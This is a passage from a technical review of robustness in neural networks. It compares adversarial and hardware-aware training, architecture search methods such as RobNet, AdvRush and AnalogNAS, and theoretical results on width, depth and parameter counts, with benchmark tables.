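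Progress since then has been slow. The best network in Bunzel's 2026 count reaches 75.28 per cent, just over a percentage point above the 2024 result. The scaling law would predict this, though it could also mean that few groups want to pay for such large runs on small photographs.

The law is based only on WideResNets, so its formula has no term for architecture. This limits its value as evidence against the importance of wiring. Another family of networks might have a smaller A or a larger α, which would make it more robust at every size.

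### Changing one choice at a time

Comparing architecture families requires training many architectures with the same recipe. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest recent attempt. It covers 19 architectures with 5 million to 90 million parameters, built from convolutions, attention or both. Several came in versions that differed in the images or method used for their initial training (pre-training), making 40 starting networks in all.

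The researchers adapted each network to six small image collections, each with about 1,000 to 7,000 training pictures. They used two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES, which trains the network on unaltered images and adds a penalty when its output for the perturbed copy differs. They also used three training schedules, which updated all weights for 50 passes through the data, all weights for five passes, or only the last layer for 50. This produced 1,440 trained networks. The researchers tested each one on unaltered images, on common corruptions such as blur, and against AutoAttack under three measures of distance, for a total of 7,200 accuracy measurements.

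A configuration's score is the sum of its accuracies over six collections and five tests, with a maximum of 30. Readers can use the published rankings to start from the best configuration and change one choice at a time.

| Change from the best configuration | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (ConvNeXt-Base, pre-training on ImageNet-22k, TRADES, 50 passes) | 19.79 |
| Pre-training on the smaller ImageNet-1k | 16.42 |
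| Standard adversarial training in place of TRADES | 15.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, about a third of the size | 15.07 |
| ViT-Base, a transformer of similar size | 9.20 |
| Five passes in place of 50 | 5.78 |

Shortening the training did the most harm, which is consistent with the view that training matters most. Replacing the convolutional ConvNeXt with a transformer did the second most, ahead of changing the size, the loss or the pre-training data. These figures contradict the claim that architecture hardly matters once the training is equal.

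It is much less clear which features of the architecture matter. According to the study's summary, convolutions work better than attention, and its large convolutional networks did score higher on average than its large attention-based ones. Individual comparisons are less consistent. When both had pre-training on ImageNet-22k followed by ImageNet-1k, the transformer Swin-Base scored 18.05 and ConvNeXt-Base 17.02. With ImageNet-1k pre-training and TRADES, ResNet-50 scored 8.87 and ConvNeXt-Tiny 15.60, although both are convolutional and similar in size. The starting networks also came from different groups with different pre-training recipes, so some of the apparent effect of architecture may be due to pre-training.

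The factors interact too strongly to assign a percentage to each. For example, changing the training data from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k raised ConvNeXt-Base from 16.42 to 19.79 but lowered ViT-Base from 12.50 to 9.20.

The training schedule also changes which network ranks first. ConvNeXt-Base came first after 50 passes, ConvNeXt-Tiny after five, and DeiT-Small, a transformer, when only the last layer was trained. ConvNeXt-Tiny and DeiT-Small both had adversarial training during pre-training, which helped much less when there was time to train everything. Another reason for caution is that each configuration got 140 minutes of computing time for tuning, so slower networks could try fewer settings.

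### Teaching language models to tolerate analogue noise

On analogue hardware, the best evidence that training matters comes from language models. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) worked with Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models trained by other companies. The original training text was not available, so they had each model generate 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained a copy of each model to reproduce the original's predictions on this text, a method called distillation.

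They combined distillation with hardware-aware training, rounding the inputs and outputs of each weight matrix to 8 bits and adding noise to the weights:

noisy weight = weight + γ · (largest weight in the column) · τ

Here τ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and γ worked best at 0.02 to 0.03. After every update, Büchel and colleagues also clipped the weights, moving any unusually large weight back to a limit set by the spread of its column.

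Clipping the weights helped more than adding noise, and combining the two worked best. Neither changes the network's wiring. Because a crossbar scales each column to its largest weight, clipping outliers lets the other weights use more of the conductance range, where device errors are smaller relative to the signal.

To test the result, they applied programming noise from a model of a 64-core phase-change chip and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks, with ten repetitions. The table gives the averages for Phi-3-mini, in per cent. Two of the methods included, quantisation-aware training and SpinQuant, are meant for digital chips. SpinQuant rotates the numbers inside a trained model so that they round more accurately.

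| Preparation of Phi-3-mini | Without weight noise | With weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.03 | 62.02 |
| Analogue training | 68.44 | 66.22 |
| Quantisation-aware training, 4-bit weights | 65.70 | 60.58 |
| SpinQuant, 4-bit weights | 63.30 | 28.71 |

The models in all four rows have essentially the same architecture, yet the damage from the same noise ranges from 2 to 35 points, a very large difference to get without changing the wiring. The trained model was also at a disadvantage, because its scores include the effect of rounding inputs and outputs to 8 bits and the unprepared model's do not.

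Training repaired only part of the damage. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 45.49 per cent without noise, 35.68 with noise, and 40.91 with noise after analogue training, which recovered about half of the loss. Scores fell further on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, noise reduced Llama's score from 45.79 to 22.59 per cent, and training raised it only to 30.75.

Noise can also change a model's behaviour in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In one safety test, Phi-3-mini refused 82 per cent of harmful requests without noise in its weights, but only 73 per cent with it. After analogue training, it refused 81 per cent under the same noise. Llama's refusal rate did not show a similar drop, so the effect may be specific to Phi-3-mini.

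These are simulations, and they add noise to only part of the network. Büchel and colleagues assumed that digital circuits would handle attention and the activation functions, while analogue arrays would do only the multiplications by stored weights. The method also takes a lot of computation. Applying it to Phi-3-mini took 96 graphics processors about 230 hours, even though it used less than 1 per cent as much text as the original training.

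Some methods reduce the training needed by learning only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation keeps the large weight matrices fixed and learns a pair of much thinner matrices whose product corrects each one. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) applied this to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The adapted model scored 78.91 per cent without noise on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a passage, and 76.21 per cent under a phase-change noise model without drift. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, included noise in the training calculations as well. They kept the original weights fixed on the arrays, and their corrections improved two Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

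It is still unclear whether these findings carry over to much larger models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that the language models in the earlier noise studies it reviews had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Even the 8-billion-parameter models tested are small compared with the models most people use.

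### Noise that changes over time

Hardware-aware training has a weakness that its supporters have to answer. A network that trains with one level of noise does best at that level and worse at others, but real chips warm up, age and differ from one another. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, dealt with this by making the noise level itself random during training:

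x ~ N(0, σ_var), with σ_var ~ N(α · σ_train, θ)

The second number in each bracket is a standard deviation. The procedure draws a noise level σ_var for each image, then adds a separate error x to every activation. σ_train is the noise level measured on the chip, and θ controls how much the noise level varies during training. On CIFAR-10, α = 0.45 and a θ of about 0.4 times σ_train worked well.

Wang and colleagues report that robustness rose from 72.3 to 97.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5 to 89.9 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset. They calculated these scores by plotting a network's accuracy at noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0 and dividing the area under the curve by the area for an ideal in which the network is retrained for every level. A score of 97.3 per cent therefore means that a single network did almost as well across that range as networks retrained for each level.

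The benefit depends on how noisy the chip is to begin with. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 58.6 to 86.5 per cent when σ_train was 0.5, but only from 37.9 to 43.2 per cent when it was 0.1. The tests simulated a series of fixed noise levels on activations, so they are better evidence that the network tolerates a wrong guess about the noise than that it tolerates a chip that changes while it runs.

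Wang and colleagues chose their settings on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, then used them unchanged on ResNet-50 and on two harder datasets, where they mostly worked. Settings that transfer are more useful to an engineer than a special structure that has to be found again for each task. However, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are similar, so this was not a demanding test of whether the settings transfer to different wiring.

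### The designs nobody tried

The studies behind this view compare few structures, all designed by hand. Bartoldson and colleagues used one family of networks, and Paiton and colleagues used two members of one family. Büchel and colleagues used two existing language models without changing their structure. Even the 19 architectures in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* are popular designs built mostly for accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training makes a WideResNet much more robust, but that doesn't rule out a different network that would gain even more from it. Experiments that vary width and depth under adversarial training test that possibility more directly.

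Bartoldson and colleagues conclude from their scaling law that real progress needs both more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, because scaling alone would take so much compute. Peng and colleagues' redesign gained 0.4 points, but the best possible redesign could gain much more.

There is already a sign of this on analogue hardware. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time and never go back. If noise causes a wrong token, every later token depends on it. A diffusion language model starts with a masked sequence and fills it in over several rounds, so it can put off a decision until it has more context. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds using measurements on a cluster of 16 analogue flash-memory chips, and found that the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise.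 They traced the advantage to the delayed decisions and ruled out the simpler explanation that errors average out over the rounds. Diffusion models also learn a different task from autoregressive ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wiring, but it did find a large gain from changing something that the training studies had held fixed.

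## The view that architecture search can find robust networks

Designing networks by hand is slow, so most studies compare a few dozen structures at most, while an automated search can compare thousands. Supporters of automated search accept that networks need adversarial or hardware-aware training. They argue that some structures gain more from it than others, and that a search will find those structures if robustness is part of its score.

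### The three parts of a search

Gambella and colleagues divide an architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. The search space is the set of architectures the program can choose from. Some spaces describe a whole network layer by layer. Others, such as NAS-Bench-201, describe one small cell that the network repeats. Repeating a cell makes the space much smaller but rules out networks whose early and late layers are wired differently.

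The search strategy decides which candidates to try next. An evolutionary search keeps the best candidates, makes small random changes to them, scores the results and repeats. A gradient-based search represents the choice of operations as adjustable numbers and optimizes them by gradient descent, the method also used to train the network's weights. Other searches use reinforcement learning or generate designs with a large language model.

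Scoring the candidate networks takes the most computation. One early method trained every candidate fully and simulated the chip that would run it, which took the equivalent of 96 days on one graphics processor (GPU). Later methods save time by training one large network whose parts all candidates share (a supernet), training a statistical model to predict a candidate's score from its description, or using quick measurements that need no training. All of these shortcuts introduce errors, and a search amplifies them because the highest of thousands of estimated scores is likely to be an overestimate.

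An ordinary search maximises accuracy alone. Slightly simplified, the version with robustness that Gambella and colleagues give is

optimise G( acc(x), rob(x, ρ, Δ) ) subject to acc(x) > a and rob(x, ρ, Δ) > r

where x is a candidate architecture, acc its accuracy without disturbance, and rob its robustness to disturbances of kind Δ and strength ρ. The rule G sets how much of one to trade for the other, and a and r are minimum values. The minimum on ordinary accuracy is necessary because a network that gives every image the same label never changes its answer under attack. In practice, methods differ mainly in what they put into Δ and how they estimate rob cheaply.

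### RobNet: a thousand samples from one large network

The RobNet paper, *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020), measured robustness directly by attacking each candidate. It searched for a cell with 14 edges. Each edge could carry a skip connection, a 3×3 separable convolution (a kind that needs less computation and filters each channel separately before mixing them), both or neither, which gives 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, possible cells.

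They began with a supernet that had both operations on every edge. For each batch of training images, they switched off a random selection of operations, attacked the remaining network with seven steps of PGD, and updated its weights on the attacked images. They then drew 1,000 random candidates, which inherited the supernet's weights, and gave each one three more epochs of adversarial training. They scored each candidate by its accuracy under PGD on held-out images. The extra training came to 3,000 epochs, enough to train 15 networks for 200 epochs each.

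The candidates averaged 50.3 per cent, though some were much weaker. Guo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the lists of operations in the best 300 and worst 300 networks. It separated the two groups with 98.7 per cent accuracy on the 600 networks it was fitted to, and nearly all its weights were positive, so networks with more connections were more robust. But adding connections in this space often means adding convolutions, and therefore parameters, so part of this effect may be due to size. When they compared networks with similar numbers of convolutions, placing more of them between consecutive nodes improved robustness in small and medium networks but had no clear effect in large ones.

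Next they let every cell in the network differ. This space is far too large to sample well, so they added a filter. For each cell, they computed a matrix

M(x) = average over image positions of (input features × output features)

and measured how far M moved when an attack changed the image x. In a sample of 50 networks, a large movement in the later cells went with a large loss of accuracy under attack, so they rejected candidates with that property before the extra training.

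The resulting network, RobNet-free, has 5.5 million parameters. After full adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 was 52.57 per cent. DenseNet-121, the best of the comparison networks, scored 47.46 per cent with 7 million parameters, and a WideResNet with 36 million scored 46.90 per cent. RobNet-free and DenseNet-121 were almost equally accurate on unaltered images. But all the comparison networks were designed by hand, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from including attacks in the score and how much came from searching at all. The gain also varied between datasets. Under the same attack, RobNet-free beat ResNet-50 by 8.4 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-100.

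### RACL: a limit on the gain

Attacking every candidate is slow, so other methods replace the attack with a formula. They usually build on DARTS, in which each edge of the supernet carries a weighted mixture of all the allowed operations:

output of an edge = Σₒ αₒ · o(input)

The program alternates between training the ordinary weights and adjusting the mixing weights α. At the end, it keeps only the operation with the largest α on each edge.

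Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, added a limit on the network's gain and called the method RACL. They used the bound that multiplies gains along a chain of layers and adds them across parallel branches, now with the mixing weights included:

gain ≤ C · Π over cells and nodes j of [ Σᵢ βᵢⱼ Σₒ αₒ λₒ ]

Here λₒ is the gain of operation o, βᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from node i to node j, and C covers the final classifier and the loss. The program estimates each convolution's gain from its current weights, then holds that gain fixed while adjusting α and β.

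Instead of single values for α and β, RACL learns a probability distribution for each. The distributions are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the value follows a normal curve. Products of log-normal variables are log-normal too, and sums are approximately so, which makes the bound itself roughly log-normal. If its logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the requirement that the bound stay below a limit λ* with probability η becomes

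ln λ* − μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(η) · σ

where Φ⁻¹(0.9), for the chosen η of 0.9, is about 1.28. To make the problem easier to solve, Dong and colleagues replaced σ with σ², so the stated confidence no longer holds exactly. With σ = 0.5, for example, the condition guarantees a probability of only about 74 per cent.

The search takes 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 and uses no attacks. After adversarial training, the network it found was 49.34 per cent accurate under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The baseline, a network found by the ordinary search method PC-DARTS, was 41.92 per cent accurate, with the same number of parameters and nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images.

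Two other results make the 7.4-point improvement look less impressive. Dong and colleagues compared RACL with the RobNets closest to it in size, but they left out RobNet-free, which is slightly smaller than the largest one they included and scored 52.74 per cent under the same attack in its own paper. They also ran the search with the gain limit but without the distributions. Under ten steps of PGD, that version scored 48.12 per cent, compared with 47.36 for PC-DARTS and 53.29 for full RACL. Most of the improvement therefore came with the distributions. Limiting the gain added less than a point by itself, which is weak support for the theory behind the method.

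### AdvRush: a penalty on curvature

Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, also started from DARTS, but penalised the curvature of the loss around each image. When the loss curves sharply, a small step can raise it much more than the slope at the image would predict. Computing all the second derivatives would take too long, so AdvRush compares the slope at two points:

penalty = γ · ‖ ∇ₓL(x + h·z) − ∇ₓL(x) ‖

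Here z is the direction FGSM would choose, scaled to length 1, and h is the step size. If the slope is the same at both points, the loss has no curvature between them and the penalty is zero. The program adds the penalty to the validation loss when it adjusts the mixing weights. It leaves the penalty out for the first 50 epochs, while the supernet learns to classify, and includes it for the last ten.

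Mok and colleagues also retrained earlier networks with the same adversarial training recipe and tested them with AutoAttack, which makes their results more useful than those reported separately for each method. All figures in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent except for the parameter counts.

| Network | Aim of the design | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
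|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 11.2 | 84.09 | 45.86 | 43.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hand-designed | 7.0 | 85.95 | 50.49 | 47.46 |
| DARTS | Search for accuracy | 3.3 | 85.17 | 50.45 | 46.79 |
| PDARTS | Search for accuracy | 3.4 | 85.37 | 51.32 | 48.52 |
| RACL | Search with limited gain | 3.6 | 84.63 | 50.62 | 47.64 |
| RobNet-free | Search with attacks | 5.6 | 85.00 | 52.09 | 48.56 |
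| AdvRush | Search with limited curvature | 4.2 | 87.30 | 53.07 | 50.05 |

The earlier gains mostly disappear here. RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121 under 100 steps of PGD falls from 5.1 points to 1.2. RACL's lead over DARTS under 20 steps of PGD falls from 4.4 points to 0.2. PDARTS, an improved version of DARTS whose score does not include robustness, does as well as RobNet-free under AutoAttack with far fewer parameters.

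AdvRush leads in every column of results, but by less than its paper's wording suggests. The reported 3.04 per cent improvement over RobNet-free under AutoAttack is relative and amounts to 1.5 percentage points. The penalty used in AdvRush's search may account for only part of that gain. The same 60-epoch search without the penalty produced a network with 52.03 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD, about one point lower than AdvRush. The ranking of the other networks also depends on training settings. A stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) moved RobNet-free from second place to fifth under 20-step PGD, although AdvRush stayed first.

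When Mok and colleagues used attacks during the search instead of a formula, adjusting the mixing weights with adversarial losses, the networks they found scored only 46 to 48 per cent under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 52.80 per cent for AdvRush. They suspect that alternately fitting clean and attacked images disrupted the search. Those networks were also smaller, with 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters, because the search had filled them with pooling, skip connections and convolutions with few parameters. Size may therefore explain some of the difference.

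### NERO-Net: evolution on undefended networks

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, object that adversarial training during a search hides what the structure contributes. Their program gives every candidate ordinary training and then attacks it with FGSM at 8/255. The score is

F = 17 · C · A / (C + 16 · A)

where C is accuracy on unaltered images and A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. This is a harmonic mean that gives C 16 times the weight of A. Until the population's average accuracy reaches 80 per cent, the program scores C alone. It also penalises networks that put nearly every image into one class.

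The search started from NSGA-Net, which came from an earlier evolutionary search and had seemed resistant to FGSM. Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates, training each for at most 30 minutes, for a total of at most 1,000 hours of training. Valentim and colleagues then trained the best candidate and NSGA-Net ten times each, which makes their comparison more reliable than most in this field. The figures below are values of A, in per cent, averaged over the ten trainings.

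| Training and attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, FGSM | 39.73 | 47.88 |
| Ordinary training, PGD with 20 steps | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 47.13 | 40.40 |

At this budget, the search raised the score it was designed to improve by eight points but improved almost nothing else. Without a defence, the winning network failed completely under PGD attack. After adversarial training, it was less robust than the network the search had started from, even though it had grown from 3.4 million parameters to 26.7 million. Accuracy under AutoAttack, counting images misclassified before the attack as errors, was 33.96 per cent for NERO-Net and about 40 per cent for NSGA-Net.

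Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training recipe suited the smaller network better, which is possible but untested. They also point to the adversarially trained NERO-Net's success against an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. It kept 70.98 per cent accuracy, ten points more than NSGA-Net. Still, using FGSM as the score was a problem that would be hard to avoid in this design, because a stronger attack would have brought nearly every undefended candidate's accuracy close to zero and left the program with no basis for choosing among them.

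### FlatNAS: tolerance of weight changes

Searches aimed at hardware disturb the weights instead of the image. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2024), in *FlatNAS*, used a score of this kind, although their goal was accuracy on corrupted images. For a network with weights w, they measured

R = average over z of [ training error at w + σ·z·w ] − training error at w

where every weight gets its own random draw z from a standard normal distribution and σ is 0.05. The average covers 20 draws, and a low R means high tolerance. The search minimises a weighted sum of R and the ordinary error rate, along with the number of parameters, and adds a penalty when a network exceeds its size limit.

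FlatNAS takes candidates from an existing supernet. Training such a supernet takes about 1,200 GPU hours but is done only once. The search starts with 100 networks and adds eight in each of 30 rounds, for 340 in all. FlatNAS trains each network with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low under the worst small change to those weights. A genetic algorithm generates new candidates and selects among them with the help of a predictor of the combined score, which is refitted in each round.

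The test used the 15 standard CIFAR-10 corruptions but no adversarial attack. The baseline was CNAS, the search program that FlatNAS extends. The results in the table are percentages, and R is an increase in error.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | R | Mean error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, ordinary training | 9.61 | 17.51 | 34.58 |
| CNAS, trained with SAM | 8.60 | 2.18 | 31.48 |
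| FlatNAS, equal weight on error and R | 9.34 | 2.11 | 26.58 |
| FlatNAS, most weight on R | 9.81 | 7.85 | 35.26 |

SAM accounts for about three points of the eight-point improvement on corrupted images, and the new architecture accounts for about five. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the networks take images at different resolutions and the corruptions had to be regenerated for each one. On CIFAR-100, the architecture contributed only two points.

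R matters more for hardware, and the architecture improved it very little. SAM cut R from 17.51 to 2.18 without changing the architecture, and the search lowered it only to 2.11. R got worse when the search gave it most of the weight, which suggests that the search was too noisy to optimise R reliably. The simulated noise also differs from a real chip's, because it is proportional to each weight and hardly changes weights near zero, whereas phase-change devices make sizeable errors even in those weights.

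### AnalogNAS: a predictor of accuracy on a noisy chip

Benmeziane, Lammie and colleagues (2023), in *AnalogNAS*, built a search around a detailed model of phase-change hardware. Its space holds about 73 billion networks related to ResNet, with varying numbers of blocks, branches and channels. The stated objective is

maximise ACC / σ subject to parameters < T₁ and monthly loss < T₂

where ACC is accuracy one day after programming the chip, σ is its standard deviation over repeated simulations, and monthly loss is the fall in accuracy between one second and one month.

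Dividing accuracy by σ is an odd choice. A network with 90 per cent accuracy and a σ of 0.5 would score higher than one with 93 per cent and a σ of 0.6, though most users would prefer the second. The published algorithm ranks candidates by predicted one-day accuracy, so the ratio may matter less in practice.

The predictor is a set of decision trees. To train it for CIFAR-10, Benmeziane and colleagues trained 1,200 networks normally and then retrained them with simulated hardware noise. The predictor learned to put pairs of networks in the right order, which is easier than predicting exact accuracies. The evolutionary search then kept the better half of its population in each round and altered the depth, width or other features of the survivors. If the Kendall correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell below 0.9, the program retrained the predictor on new examples. The search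 took 17 minutes, not counting the time needed to train the 1,200 networks.

Unusually for this field, the test included a real chip, with 64 cores of phase-change memory. The chip did the matrix multiplications, and an ordinary computer did everything else. The baseline was ResNet32, a hand-designed network of similar size, and both networks had hardware-aware training.

| | ResNet32 | AnalogNAS |
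|---|---|---|
| Weights | 464,432 | 416,960 |
| Layers | 32 | 17 |
| Accuracy without hardware noise (per cent) | 94.34 | 94.54 |
| Accuracy on the chip (per cent, mean of five runs) | 89.55 | 92.07 |
| Accuracy lost over a month, simulated (points) | 5.04 | 1.8 |

The new network lost about half as much accuracy on the chip as ResNet32. The paper's text gives slightly different chip results, which would make the gap 2.2 points instead of 2.5, but the conclusion is the same. Both networks were trained with noise and had nearly equal accuracy before running on the chip, so this is better evidence for architecture search than any of the results on adversarial attacks. However, it compares only two networks on one chip, and ResNet32 is an old design not made for analogue hardware.

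A tighter limit on monthly accuracy loss can lead to a more stable network with lower initial accuracy. The search found the same network whether the limit was 3 or 5 per cent, and that network had 93.71 per cent accuracy after a simulated day. With the limit at 1 per cent, the search found a network that lost only 0.85 points in a month but started about five points lower.

### Attacks and hardware in one search

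*RoHNAS* (Marchisio, Mrazek and colleagues, 2022) optimises networks for energy use, delay, memory and accuracy under PGD attacks. It calculates the three hardware measures from a network's dimensions for a digital accelerator. It does not simulate errors in the chip, although its description seems to suggest that it addresses both hardware noise and adversarial perturbations. The search covers convolutional networks and capsule networks, which group neurons into vectors. Its genetic algorithm keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

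Because the candidates were not adversarially trained, Marchisio and colleagues needed a very weak attack to tell them apart. They chose the perturbation size at which typical networks lose about half their accuracy. For CIFAR-10 this was 0.0003 of the pixel range, about a hundredth of 8/255. An ordinary 8-bit image can't store a change this small, because its smallest step is 13 times as large.

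They evaluated more than 900 networks after training them for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and five on simpler data. This took 2,000 GPU hours, and the final training and attacks took another 8,000. On handwritten digits, the new networks began to lose accuracy at perturbations about ten times as large as those that affected networks from NASCaps, a similar search without attacks. On CIFAR-10, the new networks behaved much like an existing capsule network at small perturbations, and one was more robust to larger ones. Because all of these perturbations were small, the results are weak evidence of how the networks would perform against the attacks used in the other studies.

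None of these seven methods scores candidates on both adversarial attacks and hardware noise. FlatNAS perturbs the weights during its search and the images afterwards, but both perturbations are random rather than adversarial. In their 2026 survey, Gambella and colleagues discuss searches for adversarial robustness and searches for in-memory hardware under separate headings. Of the 15 earlier surveys they compare, one covers adversarial robustness and another covers in-memory hardware, but none covers both.

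A search for robustness to both hardware noise and adversarial perturbations could maximise ordinary accuracy while requiring a minimum accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and another after a day on a simulated chip. Scoring candidates would be much harder than writing this objective. NERO-Net's result suggests that each candidate would need at least some adversarial training, and AnalogNAS needed noise training and repeated simulations for more than a thousand networks before its quick search could begin.

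## Whether structural differences survive adversarial training

Several groups have compared adversarially trained networks of about equal size. On CIFAR-10, a better structure usually raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. Theorists have also tried to predict the effects of width and depth, with less success.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A model can usually fit n training examples with about n parameters, for the same reason that n equations need n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit takes far more. If each example consists of d numbers, a model needs about nd parameters to fit the examples while keeping its gain from growing with n or d. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their law of robustness is

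gain ≥ (a/σ) · √(nd/p)

where p is the number of parameters, σ² is the noise in the labels (the part that no function of the input can predict), and a is how far the squared training error falls below σ². Halving the smallest possible gain therefore takes four times as many parameters.

The proof relies on a property called isoperimetry. When inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, any function with a small gain has nearly the same value on almost all of them. Such a function is very unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1. A single function with gain L matches all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least nd/L², which means L ≥ √(nd/p).

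CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million, which is more than the number of parameters in most of the networks in this section. But real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that handwritten digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, in which case a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. The robust digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues had between 0.2 and 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke used the same reasoning to estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They called these estimates highly speculative.

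The law supports the view that size matters more than how layers connect, because any two networks with equal p have the same bound. But the bound is only a lower bound on gain, so a huge network can still have a huge gain. The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, and stopping training early can prevent this. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) weakened the case for size by showing that, for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

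Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, meaning whether a model that resists attacks on its training data also resists them on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the two. For a function with gain L, squared training error R and an attacker who can move each input a distance ρ, they proved that

robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

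With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.16 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0475. A smooth function that has fitted noise must therefore do worse under attack on new data than on its training data.

From this they derived a minimum gain that grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier work that didn't consider attacks. For CIFAR-10, 50,000^(1/3,072) is 1.004, so the bound hardly grows with the amount of data. When they considered only functions with small errors, the bound also depended on ρ. Their analysis covers every function with a given gain, whatever network computes it, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to make a network wider or deeper.

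### Width, depth and the starting weights

Some theories predicted that wider networks would be less robust, which seemed to contradict the law of robustness. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to resolve the conflict. They studied fully connected ReLU networks with K layers, m units in each hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs. Their measure was the average change in output when the input moves a small random distance, divided by the largest distance allowed. With He initialisation, a common way to draw the starting weights, this sensitivity is at most about

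√(K³m/d) · e^(−m/K³) + √(o/d)

As the network gets wider, the first term rises and then falls. Taken literally, the formula peaks at m = K³/2, or 500 units per layer for a ten-layer network. Beyond that point, extra width lowers the sensitivity until it levels off at √(o/d).

The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. Under He initialisation, the bound rises with depth. LeCun initialisation, which halves the variance of the starting weights, multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(K−2), or 1/16 for ten layers. However, ReLU removes half of the signal's energy at each layer and LeCun initialisation doesn't compensate, so the winning class's lead also shrinks, which makes the smaller bound less useful. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks are hard to train with this initialisation.

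These results hold for "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their starting values. For weights that move a lot, Zhu and colleagues could analyse only two-layer networks early in training, where width improved robustness. Their experiments, on digit classifiers with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer, agreed with the predicted trends. However, none of the networks had adversarial training, and the theory assumes random perturbations, so it describes input noise more closely than attacks.

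### Wider networks need a different recipe

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and the attack fails to change the answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured these two conditions separately. They used "stability" for the share of images whose predicted label an attack could not change, whether or not that label was right.

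They trained 34-layer WideResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which penalizes a network for changing its output under attack. The weight of this penalty, λ, is usually 6. The attack was PGD with 20 steps at 8/255. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images, λ = 6 | 76.3 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| Stability, λ = 6 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
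| Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | 47.8 | 54.5 | 54.2 |
| Robust accuracy, best λ | 48.0 (λ = 9) | 55.6 (λ = 12) | 56.4 (λ = 18) |

With the usual penalty weight λ, wider networks classified more images correctly but were less stable, and going from width 5 to width 10 did not improve robust accuracy. A larger λ restored the widest network's advantage, but that advantage was only 0.8 points, even though doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Because the networks differ in size, these results don't isolate the effect of width. Changing λ for the widest network, which kept its size exactly the same, improved robust accuracy by 2.25 points.

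Most comparisons of architectures use the same training recipe for every network. This can put wider networks at a disadvantage, because the best λ depends on width.

### Where to put the parameters

A WideResNet has three stages, each a series of residual blocks (a few convolutions with a skip connection around them). The standard 34-layer version has five blocks in each stage. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, with the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for every network.

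Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under PGD attack differed by about six points depending on how the blocks were distributed across stages. Some of these networks were more robust than networks with over 80 million parameters. The five best all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, while the standard design ranked 45th. The best network had nine, seven and one blocks in its successive stages, and half as many parameters as the standard design.

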